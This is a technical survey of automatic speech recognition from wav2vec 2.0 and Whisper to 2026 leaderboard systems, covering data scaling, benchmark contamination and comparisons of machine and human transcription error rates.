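Recorded speech is plentiful but expensive to transcribe. Around 2020 researchers found good ways to train on audio without transcripts. Soon afterwards they were using hundreds of thousands of hours of audio from the web, with transcripts of uneven quality. By 2026 the largest training sets had passed the amounts of speech at which Moore's straight-line forecast reached zero error, so the forecast can now be checked.

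### Learning from audio alone

Self-supervised learning hides parts of a recording and trains a network to identify what is missing, so it needs no transcripts. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) described the best-known version for speech. A small convolutional network first turns the sound wave into one vector every 20 milliseconds. The program then hides about half of these vectors, in stretches averaging 0.3 seconds, by replacing each with the same filler vector. A Transformer reads the resulting sequence and outputs a vector $c_t$ for each time step.

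At each hidden step, the network has to pick the right answer from a list. The answer is a quantised version of the hidden vector, $q_t$, built from a limited stock of standard pieces. The network chooses one piece from each of two codebooks of 320, which allows 102,400 combinations, and it learns the codebooks during training. The list also contains 100 wrong answers, taken from other hidden steps in the same recording. Training minimises the contrastive loss

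$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\text{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

where the sum runs over every answer on the list, sim is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, and $\kappa$ is 0.1. Suppose that there are only two wrong answers. If the right one has a similarity of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.5, the right one gets 91% of the total and the loss is 0.09. If all three have a similarity of 0.5, it gets a third and the loss is 1.10. A second term in the loss encourages the network to use all the codebook entries about equally often.

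Quantising the answers made the puzzle harder, cutting the network's correct choices from 78% to 62%, but it also lowered the error rate of the recogniser built from that network from 8.58% to 7.97%. Baevski and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in unquantised answers let the network match speakers and background noise instead of learning the sounds of speech.

In the last step, fine-tuning, the developers add an output layer for letters and train the network on transcribed speech with CTC. The table gives error rates on LibriSpeech's harder test recordings for a network with 317 million weights. In every row except the last, the network had first been trained on 53,200 hours of untranscribed audiobooks.

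| Transcribed speech | WER, no language model | WER, with language model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 38.7% | 8.2% |
| 1 hour | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| 100 hours | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| 960 hours | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| 960 hours, no untranscribed audio | 7.7% | 4.6% |

The ten-minute result made the method famous because it used just 48 recordings. But it also depended on a language model trained on the text of thousands of books, which removed 79% of the errors. The 100-hour result is more impressive. An HMM hybrid trained on 100 hours, without the extra unlabelled audio, had an error rate of 18.6%.

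### Was it an algorithm or more data?

Baevski and colleagues also pretrained the network on only the audio of LibriSpeech's 960 hours, which added no new recordings. With the language model, this cut the error rate from 4.6% to 4.1%. Pretraining on the 53,200 hours instead cut it to 3.3%. By this count, the method alone accounts for 0.5 of the 1.3 points and the extra audio for 0.8. Computing power may explain some of both gains, since pretraining took 128 GPUs 2.3 days on the smaller collection and 5.2 days on the larger one.

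The 0.8 points also required a method that could learn from untranscribed audio, but wav2vec 2.0 was not the only one. In self-training, a recogniser transcribes new audio and then learns from its own transcripts. One such system scored 3.4% with the same 960 transcribed hours and extra audio from the same source, practically tying with wav2vec 2.0. But with 100 transcribed hours and the rest of LibriSpeech's audio, it scored 8.6% and wav2vec 2.0 scored 5.0%. It therefore seems right to call wav2vec 2.0 an algorithm whose main value was to make untranscribed audio useful, especially where transcripts were scarce.

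### Whisper's 680,000 hours

OpenAI instead used transcripts that were already on the web. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a family of recognisers called Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio. Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired speech in other languages with English translations. They chose a standard encoder-decoder Transformer so that the results could not be credited to a new design.

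The team still had to filter the data. Many transcripts on the web are the output of other recognisers, so they wrote rules to detect these, for example by looking for text without commas or entirely in capitals. They also discarded recordings whose spoken language didn't match that of the transcript. After training a first model, they inspected the sources on which it made the most errors and found many partial and badly aligned transcripts that the rules had missed.

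To see how much the amount of data mattered, they trained a network with 769 million weights on random parts of the collection. The hours below cover all languages and tasks.

| Hours | WER, 12 English tests | WER, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

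The first fourfold increase in training speech removed 53% of the English errors, while the last increase, of 12.5 times, removed only 9%. Under Deep Speech 2's rule that ten times the speech removes 40% of errors, the last increase would have cut English error to about 6.2%. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network may have been too small or too briefly trained to use so much speech, or that recognition may be close to the point where more speech stops helping. They didn't run tests to distinguish between these explanations.

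Making the network larger kept improving results in other languages and in translation, but brought diminishing returns in English. Across languages, error halved for every 16-fold increase in a language's training speech. That is a slope of 0.25, close to Deep Speech 2's 0.22, although languages also differ in spelling and in how closely they resemble the others in the collection.

### Results on unfamiliar recordings

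Whisper's error rate on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, was unremarkable for 2022. Radford and colleagues compared it with a wav2vec 2.0 network that had been fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. The two were equally accurate on the easier LibriSpeech recordings, but Whisper was more accurate on recordings unlike those audiobooks. Whisper had not been trained on the training part of any of the collections used in the comparison.

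| Test | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper Large V2 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, easier part | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| *Wall Street Journal*, read aloud | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Common Voice, sentences read by volunteers | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| AMI meetings, headset microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% |

Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average across all the tests except the LibriSpeech one used for matching. The most likely cause is the variety of the web recordings. Whisper's larger size doesn't explain the gap, because the smallest Whisper, with 39 million weights, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other tests, even though it got 6.7% of words wrong on the easier LibriSpeech recordings. The results also mean that much of the LibriSpeech progress described earlier carried over only partly from audiobooks to other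 speech.

Training on varied speech was no substitute for training on the kind of speech to be recognised. In 2019 a network trained on about 300 hours of Switchboard calls had an error rate of 6.8% on Switchboard test calls, half of Whisper's rate, though the two results used different scoring rules.

### Varying size, speech and computing separately

The Whisper tests used private data. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests using public speech data in 150 languages and the same training settings throughout. They trained 13 models, with 250 million to 18 billion weights, on up to 360,000 hours of speech.

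With training speech fixed at 180,000 hours, increasing model size from 250 million to 9 billion weights cut the average error on six English tests from 12.1% to 6.3%. Most of the improvement came below 2 billion weights, and going from 2 to 9 billion removed only 11% of the errors. Size helped more in languages with little training speech. In the 50 languages with the least, under 35 hours each, error fell from 59% to 45% between 1 and 9 billion weights.

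With the model size fixed at 1 billion weights, more speech of the same kind soon stopped helping in several languages. Korean, Polish and Dutch barely improved between 22,500 and 180,000 hours, then improved much more when the team added 180,000 hours from a different collection. A few languages got worse with more data, probably because similar languages interfered with them, as with Cantonese and Mandarin. The number of hours in a language predicted its error rate only moderately well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect.

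The third test measured training computation, and smaller models needed less of it to reach a given error rate. When recognising speech, though, a fixed amount of computation was better used on a larger model than on keeping more candidate transcripts. On LibriSpeech's harder recordings, a 250-million-weight model that kept ten candidates had an error rate of 8.33%, while a 4-billion-weight model that kept two and a 9-billion-weight model that kept one both had 4.52%.

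Error rates stopped falling at the top of the range. The 18-billion-weight model got 2.0% of words wrong on the easier LibriSpeech recordings, whether trained on 180,000 or 360,000 hours of audio. The 9-billion-weight model got 1.9% wrong. Chen and colleagues used the same settings for all the models and chose them for stable training rather than the best possible accuracy, which may have held the largest models back.

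### Better results with less speech

On the same LibriSpeech recordings, NVIDIA's Canary had an error rate of 1.5%. Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues (2024) report in *Less is More* that Canary beat Whisper and two other large systems in English, French, Spanish and German with about a tenth of the training data. They credit a faster variant of the Conformer, training examples made by machine translation, and better methods of balancing and blending the data. *Samba-ASR* (2025) reports that Canary was trained on 86,000 hours of speech, compared with up to 5 million for models like Whisper.

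NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 is smaller still, with 600 million weights. It is a transducer that also predicts how many frames to skip after each piece of text. On the Open ASR Leaderboard of March 2026, its average English error was 6.05%, compared with 7.44% for Whisper Large v3, and it ran about 23 times faster.

These rankings are not controlled experiments, because the systems differ in many ways at once. Parakeet v2 handles only English, unlike Whisper, and supporting more languages raises the error rate in English. When NVIDIA extended Parakeet to 25 languages, its English error rose to 6.32%. Extending Canary from 4 languages to 25 raised its English error from 6.50% to 7.15%. Both multilingual versions still beat Whisper in English, so the number of languages explains only part of the difference. Another part may come from training on the leaderboard's own collections, which include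 training recordings as well as test ones. Whisper's developers avoided these training recordings, but many later developers did not. MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B's developers, for example, say they tuned it on them.

The Lithuanian company Digisensus ran a cleaner test of what kind of speech helps. It started with 420 hours of telephone speech, then compared adding about 82 hours of ordinary spontaneous speech with adding the same amount of dialect speech. *Lithuanian Dialect Speech Recognition Study* (Jarašiūnas, 2026) reports that, on a test that included only dialect, the ordinary speech cut the error rate from 41.6% to 40.0%, while the dialect speech cut it to 31.3%. Part of the gain from dialect speech came from learning to spell dialect words as the test transcripts did. With a score that accepts either spelling, ordinary speech reduced the error rate by 1.8 points and dialect speech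 by 6.4 points, still several times as much.

### Moore's forecast, checked

Moore estimated that a recogniser would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech to make no errors. Whisper's training data reached that range in 2022, and later systems have exceeded it. *Data-Efficient On-Policy Distillation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that the encoder of Qwen3-Omni was trained on 20 million hours of transcribed audio, and uses this as the nearest public figure for Qwen3-ASR, Alibaba's related recogniser. That is about 130 times as much speech as Moore thought an eighty-year-old had heard. The error rates below are averages over eight English tests on the Open ASR Leaderboard.

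| Recogniser | Weights | Hours of training speech | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary 1B | 1 billion | 86,000 | 6.50% |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 2 billion | 174,000 | 5.33% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 1.55 billion | up to 5 million | 7.44% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 20 million (related encoder) | 5.76% |

None of the error rates is near zero, and the table shows no clear relation between hours and errors. The comparison with Moore is inexact because his line described one older system on broadcast news, while these totals cover many languages. But the newer designs should need less speech than that system did, which makes his forecast look worse. The Whisper tests suggest the forecast failed because errors don't fall in a straight line as training data grows. Whisper's English error fell by 16 points over the first fourfold increase in training data and by one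 point over the last 12.5-fold increase.

His call for methods that let systems learn more from each hour of audio has held up better, because a system trained on 174,000 hours now makes fewer errors than one trained on millions.

Totals for hours of training audio have also become harder to interpret. *Data-Efficient On-Policy Distillation* trains a network of 600 million weights on 100,000 hours, but a teacher model, Qwen3-ASR, scores the network's output during training. The network can therefore benefit from the much larger collection used to train Qwen3-ASR, which isn't counted in the 100,000 hours.

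### Language models as decoders

Many recent recognisers attach a speech encoder to a large language model, a network already trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. The encoder turns the recording into vectors, and a small connecting layer converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the transcript as if it were continuing a text. Srivastav and colleagues point out that a language model used this way has the same basic design as an ordinary Transformer decoder; it differs in the text it has already learned from.

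A recogniser can learn from text alone how rare names are spelled and which words go together. In the wav2vec 2.0 experiments, this helped most when transcribed speech was scarce. Adding a text-trained language model removed 79% of the errors with ten minutes of transcribed speech, 37% with 100 hours and 27% with 960 hours. If the trend continues, text should add little for a recogniser trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of transcribed speech.

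The leaderboard is consistent with this. In November 2025 the most accurate English systems combined a Conformer encoder with a large language model. By March 2026 the leader was Cohere's Transcribe, which has an ordinary Transformer decoder. Its error rate was 5.42%, just ahead of IBM's Granite Speech 4.0 1B (5.52%) and NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen (5.63%), which both use language models. A larger language model doesn't seem to improve accuracy much either. IBM's Granite Speech 3.3 had an error rate of 6.00% with 2 billion weights and 5.76% with 8 billion.

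*LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) tests whether a language model needs a pretrained speech encoder. Language models that read the spectra directly made 11.3% more errors than one with an encoder at one data scale, and 3.8% more at another. The encoder's pretraining therefore helped, but the language model could learn most of the same skill from transcribed speech.

One disadvantage is that a decoder that is good at predicting text can write words that nobody said.

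### Languages with little speech

English has more transcribed speech than any laboratory can easily use, but most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have almost none. *WorldSpeech* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Whisper on a few hundred hours of speech in such a language cut its error rate from 472% to 39% in Samoan and from 131% to 17% in Romansh. The initial rates were above 100% because Whisper inserted so many extra words. In a test on eleven languages, the first 200 hours helped most and the returns diminished after 500.

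Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) covers more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no recogniser had handled before. Meta enlarged a self-supervised encoder of the wav2vec 2.0 type to 7 billion weights and paid local partners to collect recordings. Speakers of a language it doesn't cover can add it with a few samples of their own. Self-supervised learning has lasted best in multilingual recognition. The system came only 53rd on the leaderboard for English, with an error rate of 8.14%, but it averaged 4.39% over five other European languages, ahead of Whisper's 4.81%.

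Meta also released a CTC version with an encoder of the same size, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The CTC version's error rate in those five languages was 5.84%, so the decoder that uses its own earlier output removed a quarter of the errors. That decoder also made recognition seven times slower.

### The best systems in late 2026

Cohere's published scores show that the remaining errors are uneven. The other column comes from the 2022 Whisper paper. The two teams tested separately, so small differences between the columns mean little.

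| Test | Whisper Large V2 (2022) | Cohere Transcribe (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, easier part | 2.7% | 1.25% |
| LibriSpeech, harder part | 5.2% | 2.37% |
| TED-LIUM, lectures | 4.0% | 2.49% |
| VoxPopuli, European Parliament | 7.3% | 5.87% |
| AMI, meetings | 16.9% | 8.13% |

Company earnings calls were even harder, with an error rate of 10.86%. For recordings longer than 30 seconds, ElevenLabs's Scribe v2 had the lowest average error rate in March, at 7.32%, while the best open model averaged 9.73%. Scribe v2 also led in the five European languages, at 2.67%.

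Averages from before and after May 2026 are not directly comparable, because the leaderboard removed TED-LIUM, a fairly easy test, that month. Without it, Cohere's average rises from 5.42% to 5.84% with no change in the system. In October NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which has 30 billion weights but uses only about 4 billion at a time. InfoCity's *Nvidia представила открытую ИИ-модель Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe для распознавания речи* (2026) reports an average of 5.33% and first place among open models. Another open model, ARK-ASR-3B, had already scored 5.04% by July, so the first-place claim may depend on which tests and entries were counted. NVIDIA also released a public collection of about 844,000 hours of speech in 48 languages.

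Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, runs a separate test on which error rates are lower. StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR led it in September with 1.7%, almost two thirds below its predecessor's 4.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe came fifth in August with 2.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5 on AA-WER with 2.6% error rate* (2026). Neither report gives the training data or computing behind these systems, so we can't tell what caused StepFun's improvement. Chen and colleagues class the training data as undisclosed even for Whisper and Canary.

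WER also hides differences that matter to users. In December the leaderboard added 300 recordings of workplace speech full of exact values such as file paths and phone numbers. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports that Whisper Large v3 and the multilingual Parakeet both had error rates near 10%, but Whisper got 87% of the exact values right and Parakeet 79%.

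### Learning the test

Some of the recent gains on public tests may not be gains in recognition. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, August 2026) describes what 11 open models did when the official transcript was wrong. In one European Parliament recording from the VoxPopuli dataset, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr. President", but the transcript omits "Thank you". Six of the models omitted it too. When a synthetic voice unconnected with the Parliament spoke the same sentence, all 11 models included "Thank you".

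*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) tested models on recordings in which numbers had been silenced. On LibriSpeech, some of the strongest models still wrote the missing number in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. They did so less often on new recordings, which the paper describes as European Parliament speeches from June 2026 and audiobooks by 14 new readers, so guessing from context can't fully explain the result. Several models also wrote "Mr" or "Mister" depending on which collection a recording came from, although the two sound identical.

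Developers may have trained these models on the test recordings, but a model could also learn a collection's transcription habits from its official training part and then recognise the collection by its sound. In either case, its score overstates how well it would do elsewhere. About 3% of the words in VoxPopuli's transcripts appear to be wrong, and the affected models reproduced 18% to 30% of these errors. That would lower their measured error rates by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points on that test and by about 0.1 points on an average of eight tests. The effect on the average is about as large as the gap between first and third place in March, but these effects are much too small to explain the halving of errors on AMI since 2022.

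Test data also sometimes ends up in training data. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) found a published system with an error rate of 17.5% whose description lists a standard Swiss German test set among its training data. The paper's best error rate without such material was 25.6%. It also cites a 2025 finding that two thirds of LibriSpeech's test sentences appear in text commonly used to train language models, which could improve the test scores of any recogniser that uses a language model as its decoder.

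In May 2026 the leaderboard added private recordings from two data companies, as Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains. The default average excludes them, partly because developers who buy other speech from the same companies could have an advantage. Including them changes the ranking, and by July it moved Zoom's Scribe from fourth place to first.

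## 1997 to 2026: machines compared with human listeners

An error rate is hard to judge without knowing how many errors a person would make on the same recording. In 1997 Lippmann collected the tests that allowed this comparison and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people. Since 2016 some laboratories have claimed human parity, meaning that a system makes no more errors than human transcribers on a given test. The human error rate in these claims depends on who transcribes, how carefully they work, and which scoring rules are used.

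### The gap in 1997

Lippmann compared the lowest published human and machine error rates for six collections of recordings. The last column below is the machine's rate divided by the human rate.

| Task | People | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits | 0.009% | 0.72% | 80 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 1.6% | 5% | 3 |
| Resource Management, with grammar | 0.1% | 3.6% | 36 |
| Resource Management, no grammar | 2% | 17% | 9 |
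| Business news, headset | about 0.4% | 6.6% | 17 |
| Business news, Radio Shack microphone | 0.8% | 24% | 30 |
| Switchboard conversations | 4% | 43% | 11 |
| Keywords missed in Switchboard calls | 7.4% | 31.1% | 4 |

Some of these ratios are unreliable. The human digit result comes from three listeners who heard only the 70 recordings that other people had misheard in a degraded, synthesised version. Using those other people's error rate of 0.105% instead would make the machine only seven times worse. The 0.1% human error rate for Resource Management comes from one listener, who missed three words out of 2,561. The letters comparison understates the gap, because people were tested on letters run together and the machine on letters spoken one at a time.

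The human figures also overstate how well people do. In the business news test, Deshmukh and colleagues let 15 listeners replay each sentence as often as they liked. Individual listeners got 2.2% of words wrong. Correcting misspelt names lowered this to 1.6%, and a majority vote among three listeners lowered it to 0.4%. Correcting spelling seems fair, since a machine can't misspell a word on its own list. The vote is harder to defend because it removes lapses of attention, which are part of how one person performs. With the headset, a single listener with uncorrected spelling got 2.0% of words wrong, so the machine made about three times as many errors as that listener, rather than 17 times as many.

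In a European study that Lippmann reviews, three recognisers got about five times as many words wrong as native listeners did on newspaper sentences. The recognisers' average error rate was 12.6%, compared with 2.6% for native listeners and 7.4% for non-native listeners. "About ten times" is therefore a fair summary of the gap between people and machines at their best, but ordinary listeners had a smaller lead on clearly read speech.

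The difference between machines and human listeners was clearer in noise. Deshmukh and colleagues also played newspaper sentences mixed with car noise to 12 listeners. The listeners' individual error rate was 2.0% with no added noise and 2.1% when the speech had ten times the power of the noise. At that noise level, the machine's error rate was 12.8%, even after it had adapted to the noise.

### Better hearing or better guessing?

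People seem to have done better partly because they heard the sounds more accurately and partly because they were better at guessing words from context.

In an informal game, people guessed the next word of a sentence, and their perplexity was at most a third of a trigram model's. A machine with a language model that good would make about 42% fewer errors, by the rule that error grows with the square root of perplexity. That would shrink a tenfold gap to about sixfold, so better guessing can't explain the whole gap. People also made far fewer errors when they had little to guess from. The "no grammar" row in the table shows this by comparing a machine that treated all words as equally likely with people who heard nonsense such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive".

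The spectra that machines worked from contained most of the necessary information. Six people trained to read spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's spectrum changes over time, identified spoken letters by eye and got 9% wrong on average. The best reader got 5% wrong, the same as the machine.

People rely heavily on context to understand casual speech. Listeners who heard fragments cut from conversations got about 45% of words wrong when the fragments lasted 0.3 seconds, 15% at one second and 5% at two seconds. Shinozaki and Furui (2003), in *An assessment of automatic recognition techniques for spontaneous speech*, limited the context for both people and a speech recogniser. Each heard three words from a Japanese presentation and chose the most likely word from a dictionary. People made about half as many errors as the recogniser.

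This twofold gap is much smaller than the 11-fold gap on Switchboard, which suggests that much of the human advantage in conversation came from using longer stretches of speech. The language, task and recogniser also differed, so the two ratios can't be used to calculate how much of the advantage came from this. Shinozaki and Furui attributed the remaining machine errors partly to vague and variable pronunciation.

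A longer stretch of speech also lets a listener get used to a voice. In a Japanese experiment that Lippmann describes, people misidentified 24% of syllables in noise when one speaker said them all and 30% when the speaker kept changing. Hearing three syllables from a new speaker removed the difference. The ARPA systems needed about two minutes of speech to adapt to an unfamiliar accent.

### Microsoft's claim of parity

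Machine error on Switchboard fell from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000 and 8.0% in 2015, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015). Researchers usually compared these rates with a human rate of 4%, which came from Lippmann's paper. His source was a personal communication about the accuracy of Switchboard's transcribers, and nobody had measured human error on the calls laboratories used as a test.

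Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, measured human error rates in transcribing phone calls. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the team added NIST's 2000 test to the batch without comment. One person transcribed each piece and another corrected it. The human error rate was 5.9% on the Switchboard calls and 11.3% on CALLHOME's family calls. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and the team announced parity with human transcribers.

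These differences are not statistically significant, so the result is a tie. The machine's error rate was still far below the 16.1% that the 2011 deep network had scored on the same Switchboard calls. Xiong and colleagues' tests show roughly where the improvement came from.

| System | Switchboard | CALLHOME |
|---|---|---|
| One network, about 300 hours of speech, n-gram language model | 10.0% | 19.2% |
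| + neural language models | 7.7% | 17.0% |
| + 2,000 hours of speech instead of 300 | 6.6% | 12.5% |
| + several networks combined | 5.8% | 11.0% |

About four fifths of the fall in the error rate from 16.1% to 5.8% took place with roughly the same amount of transcribed speech. The language models learned from more text, including 191 million words from the web, and the networks needed much more computing. Training them on one GPU would have taken many weeks or months. Adding more transcribed speech removed over a quarter of the remaining errors on CALLHOME, compared with 14% on Switchboard. The smaller training set contained no family calls, and the larger one had more varied speech.

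### Why the human figure moves

IBM's researchers thought a 5.9% error rate was too high for people and ran their own test. They described it in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). They hired three transcribers with good records, taught them the conventions used in the official transcripts, and had a fourth person check their work. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 hours for each hour of speech.

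| | Switchboard, before check | Switchboard, after check | CALLHOME, before check | CALLHOME, after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriber 1 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Transcriber 2 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Transcriber 3 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |

IBM's own system had error rates of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CALLHOME. Saon and colleagues compared it with the best transcriber, at 5.1% and 6.8%, and concluded that no system had reached human parity. On Switchboard this conclusion depends on which transcriber is used, because the machine beat Transcriber 1 even after the check. On CALLHOME the machine was well behind all three transcribers. Later that year, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to IBM's best transcriber.

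Checking lowered the human error rate by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, so it can't explain why Microsoft's transcribers did so much worse than IBM's on CALLHOME. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, suggest that the difference was due to context. IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's heard short pieces of one side at a time. Microsoft's system was given the same pieces, which made the comparison fair but deprived the transcribers of context that people normally have.

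On a similar set of calls, very careful transcribers disagreed with one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick transcribers on 9.6%. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a finding that 95% of the disagreements between very careful transcribers were matters of judgement, such as how to write contractions and half-spoken words. When the error rate on these calls is below about 4%, many of the remaining "errors" may therefore be defensible differences of opinion.

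The scoring rules can matter more than any of this. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist correct the Switchboard test's official transcripts. A program had expanded every contraction, turning "I'm" into "I am" whatever the speaker said, and most of the corrections reversed this. With the corrected transcripts and some changes to the scoring rules, the error rate of a newer IBM system fell from 4.6% to 2.3%. Under the same rules, two human transcription services scored 4.3% and 4.8%, and two others scored about 12% and 13%.

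By that measure the IBM system made about half as many errors as the best service. The linguist had consulted the human transcripts but none of the machine ones, so any bias should have favoured people. But the system had advantages too, because most of the test speakers were in its training data, its developers had adjusted its settings on the test itself, and it received the calls already cut into utterances. The best commercial recogniser that had to divide the calls itself had an error rate of 4.5%, close to the rates of the two better human services. Faria and colleagues, who work for a speech recognition company, did not rescore the transcripts from IBM's carefully chosen transcribers of 2017, whose 5.1% error rate would probably have fallen too.

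It is therefore reasonable to claim that, on Switchboard, machines matched paid transcribers doing ordinary work. The evidence that they surpassed careful transcribers is much weaker.

### The same mistakes, mostly

Stolcke and Droppo compared the human and machine transcripts from Microsoft's 2016 experiment and found mostly the same errors. People and the machine both confused "was" with "is" and "a" with "the", and both dropped short words such as "I", "it" and "and". Speakers who were hard for the machine to transcribe also tended to be hard for people, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CALLHOME.

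The one clear exception was that the machine wrote "uh-huh" for "uh" 29 times in the Switchboard calls, while people did so 4 times. "Uh" tells the other person to wait and "uh-huh" tells them to carry on, so anyone following the conversation would seldom confuse them. Xiong and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the hurried transcripts used for training had already mixed them up. Either way, the confusion added only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

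People also left out more words than the machine did, while the machine more often wrote the wrong word. In transcripts from the cheapest service that Faria and colleagues tested, about 97% of the words were right, but the transcripts contained only 88% of the words spoken.

Stolcke and Droppo then asked visitors at a speech conference to tell human transcripts from machine transcripts. Each trial showed one of each beside the official transcript, with the errors marked. The visitors picked out the human version in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. They saw single utterances and heard no audio, so the test would have missed differences that build up over a whole conversation.

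The two also checked whether the machine had benefited from having 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers in its training data. It made fewer errors on those speakers than on the other four (5.9% against 7.5%), but so did the human transcribers (6.0% against 7.7%), who had not trained on any of them. The other four speakers were probably harder to understand, although four people are too few to rule out some benefit from familiarity.

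### Speakers and situations outside the test

Parity with human listeners on American telephone calls is little evidence of how accurate recognisers are for other speakers. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University tested recognisers from five large companies on recorded interviews. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was about as wide when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in wording did not cause it. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 had shown a similar gap between American and Indian accents.

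People as well as machines can fail to understand disordered speech. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser built for one Czech speaker with dysarthria, a weakness of the muscles used in speech, and measures errors in characters instead of words. Eight people who didn't know the speaker had an error rate of 118%, so they understood essentially nothing. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best of them had 42%, which was better than the personalised recogniser by a statistically significant margin. The other three usually relied on seeing the speaker and asking questions, so knowing someone well helps most when it includes practice at listening without those aids.

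Recordings of young children's surroundings are also hard for both people and machines. *Challenges in Automated Processing of Speech from Child Wearables* (2025) tested programs that label who is speaking in recordings from devices that children wear all day, which is an easier task than transcription. On a score out of 100 that penalises both missed speech and false alarms, a second human annotator averaged 70 when compared with the first, and the best program built on Whisper averaged 54. For speech from children other than the wearer, the scores were 60 and 21.

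When several people talk at once, listeners can follow one voice by where it comes from and how it sounds. In *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), nine volunteers repeated a target voice's sentence correctly 92% of the time in clips where the voices varied in position. A modern recogniser did little better than chance on most of the paper's tasks. It did much better on overlapping speech when another program separated the voices first, as the best systems for meetings do. With only nine listeners and one recogniser, the study is weak evidence for the size of the gap, but machines' poor scores at dinner parties also suggest that listeners do better.

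### Where machines now do better

People's clearest advantage over machines used to be in recognising speech in noise, but machines have done better in several recent tests. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe recordings in which the noise ranged from a tenth to nearly twice the power of the speech. They then gave the same recordings to several recognisers. The error rates below are converted from the paper's accuracy scores.

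| | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| QuartzNet | 5.4% | 41.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.9% | 29.8% |
| Whisper Base | 2.6% | 14.6% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 3.0% | 5.0% |

In noise, Parakeet made about a third as many errors as people. The listeners were not professional transcribers, and the sentences were mostly unrelated, which made guessing difficult. The listeners also did worse on clean speech than Deshmukh's had in 1996. The result therefore shows that machines can beat ordinary listeners on a hard task, but it doesn't measure the best that people can do.

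In the table, the recognisers are within 3.5 points of one another on clean speech, but their error rates in noise range from 5% to 42%. Whisper Base has less than a quarter as many weights as wav2vec 2.0 but made half as many errors in noise, so model size again can't explain the difference. De Oliveira and colleagues credit training on large collections that include noisy speech, together with the language knowledge built into the better models. Removing the noise with a separate program before transcription made both people and the best recognisers less accurate.

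Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested native British listeners on speech in static noise and pub noise, with speakers who sometimes wore a cotton face mask. The University of Zurich's summary, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, reports that people generally outperformed the two families of recogniser tested. But the newest recogniser, Whisper Large v3, outperformed people in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. Pub noise contains other voices, and machines have been weakest at following one voice among many.

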